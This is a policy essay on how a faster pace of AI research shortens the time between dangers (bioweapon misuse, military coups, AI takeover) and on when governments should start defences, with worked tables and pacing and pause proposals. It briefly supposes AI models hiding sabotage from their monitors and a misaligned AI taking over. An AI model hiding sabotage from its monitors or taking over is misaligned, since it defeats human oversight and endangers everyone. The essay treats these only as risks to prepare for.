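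Forecasts of when research will be automated vary widely. A METR model from February 2026, which simplifies the AI Futures Project's model, predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that last months. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's figures, that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

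METR's report led some people to expect superintelligence sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said it made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year. These views combine an earlier start with a faster takeoff, and only a faster takeoff brings the dangers closer together. A doubling of the pace before full automation is also limited evidence about what happens afterwards. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

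### What a doubled pace does to the spacing

Suppose again that two dangers are three years apart at the pace of progress before October 2025, and that the defence against the later one is a law that takes two years to prepare. Dividing three years by each estimate of the current pace, expressed as a multiple of the earlier pace, gives the time available.

| Estimate of the current pace | Multiplier | Time between the dangers | Position of the two-year law |
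| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 28 months | Ready 4 months early |
| Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 | 26 months | Ready 2 months early |
| METR's central estimate | 2 | 18 months | 6 months late |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 12 months | 12 months late |

In this example, the law is just in time if Ord is right and half a year late if METR is. Whether a government can deal with the dangers one after the other therefore depends on which line through Anthropic's test scores is right. If the law took slightly longer to make, it would be late on either estimate.

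The pace may also keep increasing. If it starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year, the same three years of progress take about 12 months, compared with 18 at a constant doubled rate. But METR measured well-specified tasks, which are more like hacking than like laboratory biology or running an army. A doubled pace is therefore better evidence about when AI will be able to run cyber operations alone than about when it will make a coup feasible.

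### Measurements that would settle the question

To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report this. Companies could also check their records to see whether the ideas that did best in small experiments also did best in full-sized models. If they usually did, a shortage of computing power would be less likely to stop an intelligence explosion. Tracking the time from starting one model to using it to build the next would show whether Ord's generation time is shrinking.

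AI's share of the speedup is harder to measure from records, because Anthropic adopted better models, new training methods and larger budgets at about the same time. To help isolate it, a company could randomly assign some research teams to use its newest model and others to use a model from six months earlier, then compare what they achieved. The teams using the older model would lose some progress, so a company in a close race has a strong reason not to run the experiment. Even so, a few weeks of such data would be better evidence than staff polls.

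The main explanations will also become easier to tell apart over time. If Anthropic's doubling came from a new training method, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. Ability tests may not show the difference clearly, a problem summed up in the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

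On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. If that rate doubled every year, scores after six months would be only about 3 points higher than if it stayed constant. That difference would be hard to detect, because the uncertainty in a single model's score can span almost 11 points. After a year, the difference would be about 13 points and much easier to see. But in the accelerating case, the three years of progress between the two dangers in the example would also take roughly a year, so a government that waited a year for clearer evidence of acceleration would have no time left to prepare for the later danger.

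## When to shift priorities in each scenario

If waiting for clear evidence of acceleration can leave too little time to prepare, a government has to decide in advance when to start work on each danger. Work on a defence must begin at least one lead time (the time needed to get the defence ready) before AI crosses the danger threshold. When the thresholds are years apart, officials can apply this rule to one danger after another, but when they are only months apart, officials have to start on every danger before the first one arrives.

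### Following the danger

This example uses invented lead times for three defences. A rule that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA takes 12 months to put in place, a law on who may command military AI takes 24, and a system of inspections for misaligned models inside AI companies takes 30. As before, AI able to carry out a coup is three years of progress beyond AI able to help with a bioweapon, and we assume that AI able to take over by itself is another three years of progress beyond that. The table shows the latest month in which work on each defence can begin, counting from month 0, when AI crosses the bioweapon threshold.

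| Defence | Lead time | Latest start at the reference pace | Latest start at twice the pace | Latest start at ten times the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening rule (misuse) | 12 months | Month −12 | Month −12 | Month −12 |
| Law on military AI (power concentration) | 24 months | Month 12 | Month −6 | Month −20.4 |
| Inspections of AI companies (misalignment) | 30 months | Month 42 | Month 6 | Month −22.8 |

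At the reference pace, one team of officials could do all three jobs in turn, provided someone else kept enforcing the earlier rules. The team would finish the screening rule in month 0, write the military law between months 12 and 36, and set up the inspections between months 42 and 72. At twice the pace, the jobs overlap and the government needs two teams. At ten times the pace, it needs three, and the order of the work reverses. Work on the inspections has to start first because they take longest to set up, even though they guard against the last danger to arrive.

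Shifting priorities only once the threshold is reached is too late at any takeoff speed. If the government starts work on the military law only when a coup becomes feasible, in month 36 at the reference pace, the law takes effect in month 60, leaving two years unprotected. If the chance of a successful coup is 2 percent in each unprotected year, the wait adds about 4 percentage points of risk. It may add more, because by then anyone planning a coup could use the same AI to obstruct the law.

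A sequential plan therefore needs triggers, meaning observable signs that a threshold is one lead time away. For coups, the trigger might be an army exercise in which AI does most of a headquarters' work. For an AI takeover, it might be a test in which models regularly hide sabotage from their monitors. The right trigger also depends on the pace of progress. If a law takes two years to put in place, its trigger must come two years of progress before the threshold at the reference pace. At twice that pace, it must come earlier, when the remaining progress would have taken four years at the reference pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled would be a reason to move triggers earlier.

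Forecasting errors are another reason to start earlier. Suppose the coup threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between months 24 and 48. A government that aims for the middle of that range starts work on the law in month 12, finishes in month 36 and has an even chance of being late. To be sure of finishing in time, it has to start in month 0.

Because small steps may never prompt a decision by themselves, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes agreeing beforehand on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50 percent of the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic reports a different measure, the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. If that share kept rising as fast as it did between March and August 2026, it would pass 50 percent around January 2027. If work on a law began then and took two years,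 the law would be ready in early 2029. Governments may already be behind, since Amodei worried in a June 2026 essay that early policy actions were at least a year out of step with AI.

### What future AI can take over

In a software-driven takeoff, people can't wait until later to shift priorities. A biosecurity expert who planned to move to another danger once AI reached the bioweapon threshold would have 3.6 months to do so at ten times the reference pace, which is barely enough time to change jobs. But fast progress would also produce AI that could do some of the work, so people preparing for such a takeoff have to ask which problems they can leave to it.

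MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a test for whether to work on a problem now or leave it to aligned superintelligence. Any one of three conditions is a reason to start now: the problem may arrive before AI can help with it; the chance to act may close early, either because today's decisions set lasting precedents or because the work takes years whoever does it; or people may agree more easily while nobody knows who will end up with power. They offer this test in reply to the sceptical argument that only alignment is worth working on now, because no other preparation will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and it can solve the remaining problems if it is aligned.

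By this test, it would make sense to build vaccine factories and delivery networks early and leave much of the design work to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and the same probably goes for vaccine designs. AI would help much less with factories and delivery networks. Some defence also has to exist before superintelligence, because a bioweapon attack could come before then.

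A law on military AI fails the test in all three ways, so none of it can safely wait. Coups may become feasible before an AI takeover does, and whoever seized power would control any superintelligence that came later. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. Agreement is also easier in advance. Suppose two rival factions each have an even chance of dominating the country, and each values a share of power at the square root of that share, so a little power is worth much more than none. Without a deal, each expects a value of 0.5. If they agree to split power 80–20 in the winner's favour, each expects 0.67, so both should sign. Once one side has won, honouring the deal gives it 0.89 instead of 1, so the winner has no reason to accept the law unless already bound by it.

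Alignment is the one problem that people cannot leave to aligned superintelligence, because they have to solve it first. They might get help from weaker systems that they can still check. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross agreed limits. This would have to happen even earlier, because the union would have great influence while companies need its members but lose most of it once AI could do their jobs.

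Early work, such as collecting good data or writing clear research questions, could also let AI contribute to a problem a few months sooner. At ten times the reference pace, three months would bring two and a half years of progress. Governments could train civil servants and approve secure systems for sensitive work, so that officials can use good AI advice when they need it. But the test assumes that the people who control superintelligence would want to use it for these purposes. It also doesn't rank the problems that cannot wait, and several of them may need the same people.

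### Which priorities need years of preparation

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prioritize finding out how far AI companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. They say governments have to prepare for all three in advance because progress would outpace normal policymaking.

Reporting on AI companies' internal use of AI could begin soonest, since the companies already hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what to report, so legislators could amend those laws instead of writing new ones. Stronger measures would take longer. For example, governments could place independent auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear power plants, but they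 would first have to find and train the auditors.

The second priority includes limits on how fast AI ability may rise, isolated computer networks for automated research, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. A government with the necessary legal powers might impose some of these quickly. International limits need much more preparation, because countries can't rely on an agreement until they have developed ways to check one another's compliance. Chan and colleagues also recommend simulating an intelligence explosion in war games, which would take far less time to organise.

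Most of the slow work falls under the third priority, so a government that took the priorities strictly in order would leave some of its slowest work until last. Chan and colleagues warn that some safeguards, whether laws, institutions or physical defences, need years of work and will not be ready in time if a government waits for the dangerous capabilities to appear. They recommend starting now on medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, rules that keep government AI within the law, and AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. They also want citizens to have timely access to AI good enough to detect and contest abuses. These measures deal with misuse and power concentration, while the measures against misalignment fall mostly under the first two priorities.

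### Deciding without knowing the speed

Nobody yet knows whether the takeoff will be compressed, but a government can still compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the takeoff is too fast for work that starts later to finish in time. Let B be the harm that an early start would prevent in that case, and W the cost it would waste otherwise. Starting now is better when

pB > (1 − p)W,

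which means that p has to exceed W / (B + W). The table applies this to three measures, with invented costs and benefits.

| Measure | B, in billions of dollars | W, in billions of dollars | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft the military AI law and train inspectors | 5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Build standby vaccine factories | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Stop all frontier AI training for a year | 100 | 300 | 75% |

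With p at 30 percent, the government should start on the law and the factories but not stop training. The law is an especially easy choice because its expected benefit is $1.5 billion and its expected waste is $0.14 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that much of the useful preparation has little downside if it proves unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

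The right value of p depends on the defence. For a measure that takes three months, only a very fast takeoff counts as compressed. For a law that takes two years, and two dangers that would be three years apart at the reference pace, any takeoff faster than 1.5 times that pace counts as compressed. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already higher than that. So someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could still give p a high value for the slowest defences.

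W is also often smaller than the full cost. If the takeoff turns out to be gradual, the country will still need a law on military AI and can use much of the early drafting. If half the money spent early keeps its value, W falls to 0.1 billion dollars and the break-even probability falls to about 2 percent.

Governments can improve the odds further by doing the slow, cheap part of a job first. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. Suppose 18 of the 24 months needed for the military law go on hiring experts, drafting and testing inspection methods, and only the last six on passing the law and bringing it into force. If the government does the first part now, it will need only six months' lead time. It could then wait for the bioweapon threshold before passing the law and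 still be in time at up to six times the reference pace, instead of 1.5 times.

Some groups have looked for measures that make sense at any takeoff speed. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations compared two very different economic futures. They then worked backward to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case. This approach favours measures with a low W and could miss expensive ones that are worthwhile only because the compressed case would be so bad.

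### Objections to an early start

People who understand both AI and military law are scarce, and an expert who starts early on one danger has to stop working on another. That cost, C, arises whichever way the takeoff goes. Including it raises the break-even probability to

(W + C) / (B + W).

If the engineers for the standby vaccine factories would otherwise have done work worth 2 billion dollars, the probability needed to justify the factories rises from 20 to 28 percent, so at p = 30 percent they only just pass. For this reason, shifting priorities often means training new people instead of moving existing ones. Money is easier to move between fields than specialists are. A virologist, for example, may be of little use in alignment research, so moving them there would lose a lot of useful biosecurity work and gain little.

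Early work can also become obsolete. A law that applies only to training runs above a certain size will miss dangerous models once companies learn to build them with less computing power. Researchers may spend years on an AI supervision method that nobody needs after the next change in training methods. Officials can limit this loss by working on rules that are likely to last, such as who has authority to stop a dangerous project and how inspectors get access.

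A large workforce may not make up for a late start, because some research stages have to follow one another and sceptics need time to examine new ideas before they accept them. If a safety method needs five consecutive stages of six months each, hiring ten times as many people will not cut the total from 30 months to three. Every company with a powerful model also needs time to learn the method and start using it.

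A more basic objection is that effort achieves more when there is more time. There may be little anyone can do in a very fast takeoff, whereas a slower one leaves time to pass laws, train new researchers and grow a fund, which at 15 percent a year would roughly quadruple in a decade. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of a coup by 3 percentage points in a gradual takeoff but by only 1 point in a compressed one. If the probability p of a compressed takeoff is 30 percent, the gradual case contributes 2.1 points to the expected benefit and the compressed case only 0.3.

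The decision is about when to start the programme, but those figures show its total value. A government that waits a year can still get almost all of the 3 points in a gradual takeoff, but it loses the full 1 point in a compressed one. Starting now therefore adds 0.3 points in expectation, nearly all of it from the compressed case, even though the programme does more good in the gradual case. The objection is stronger if nothing would work in a compressed takeoff, since B would then be close to zero.

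The right priorities also differ between people. Someone who already understands the field and can act this month has an unusual advantage if little time remains, because few others could start soon enough. A funder with billions of dollars may struggle to spend them well within a year, and could reasonably put more into projects that produce results over ten years.

### Slowing research to restore the gaps

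Companies and governments can influence the pace of AI research. In the running example, slowing research from ten times the reference pace to 1.5 times would lengthen the gap between bioweapons and coups from 3.6 months to 24, just long enough for the military law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AI above a stated level of ability is developed, either in one country or internationally.

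The most ambitious proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place where inspectors can check it.

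Plan A is temporary by design. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that a permanent pause would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse circumstances, and that the chance of someone secretly building superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts.

The timing of a pause determines which dangers it separates. Plan A adds five years between AI as good as the best human experts and superintelligence. This pause would help separate the risk of coups from the risk of takeover by a far more capable AI. It would not separate misuse from coups if AI were already capable enough for both by 2035, although the slower progress after 2029 might.

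Individual companies have strong reasons not to slow down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains customers by arriving early, while all share the risk of losing control of AI. In the model, racing companies spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent.

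If only one company adopts the slow pace, the others cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved by the common rule. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, though it thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

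These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent rather than 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The rule is also extreme, since it allows companies to spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on research. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the process takes 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent. The model covers only misalignment, so it leaves out any effect of a slower pace on misuse or coups.

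In the model, the common rule delays the dangers much more than it separates them. At full speed, AI gets halfway along Gan's scale of ability in month 15 and finishes in month 18. Under the common rule, it gets halfway at about month 64 and finishes at about month 69. Nearly all the extra time comes in the first half, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and better AI keeps speeding up research. If a coup became feasible at the halfway point and an AI takeover at the end, governments would have four more years to prepare for both, but the gap between them would grow only from about three months to five. To separate them further, the companies would have to tighten the limit as AI improved, or pause between the two thresholds as Plan A does.

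### The proposals of autumn 2026

Support for pacing grew quickly within AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The request fits the lead-time rule because it was for help preparing for a slowdown and left open whether to have one. The AI Futures Project went further and argued that the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, and that this would take little time to set up.

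The government chose a lighter approach, a voluntary accord. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests them, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

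Gan points out that the accord does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, if the audits led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also go faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. The audits may still help later, because a government that wanted to limit speed would need people who know how to inspect AI companies.

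A speed limit also requires a metric. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies compare their models' perplexity, the measure behind its loss curve, and Altman hoped the industry could agree on common limits. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft then published a score for one of its models on OpenAI's test. The scores were directly comparable because both companies' models split text into tokens the same way, which not all companies' models do. He also notes that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This is consistent with Gan's argument that companies need a rule that binds them all.

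### What slowing down would cost

A speed limit would give power to whoever enforces it, and so would intrusive inspections. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow every company except one. One reader of the Plan A announcement thinks a government convinced that superintelligence is dangerous would probably take over the AI companies, and finds it strange that the plan doesn't address this. A speed limit meant to keep misalignment separate from the other dangers could therefore make a coup easier.

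OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes rather than be left to any one company. That would help if legislators and courts had the expertise and access to examine the evidence themselves. Gan also considers a way to slow the race without a central authority. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals and people planning attacks could read the rest.

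Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, which Gan's model leaves out. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 5 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each year of delay would then mean 3 million more deaths. Counting only deaths, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by more than 0.3 percentage points. The economy could still grow quickly at a slower pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project expects average real wealth to rise about 200-fold during the 2030s under Plan A, or by 70 percent a year. If that is right, institutions would still face something like a century of change in a decade, even with superintelligence delayed.

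The greatest obstacle to a pause may be rivals who do not slow down. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A leader could therefore pause alone for a while, but not for five years.

If both countries pause, each must be able to detect the other cheating in time to respond. That gets harder even if neither cheats, because both keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed research could catch up in less than six months instead of 12. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32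 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, or a limit on new chips as well as on research.

Slowing down at home can backfire while a rival races. In the same model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country safer but raises the chance of global catastrophe, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is highly capable and the follower can catch up. Verification between countries has one of the longest lead times of any defence, and countries can start on it before deciding whether to pause. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for a rapid rise in AI ability.
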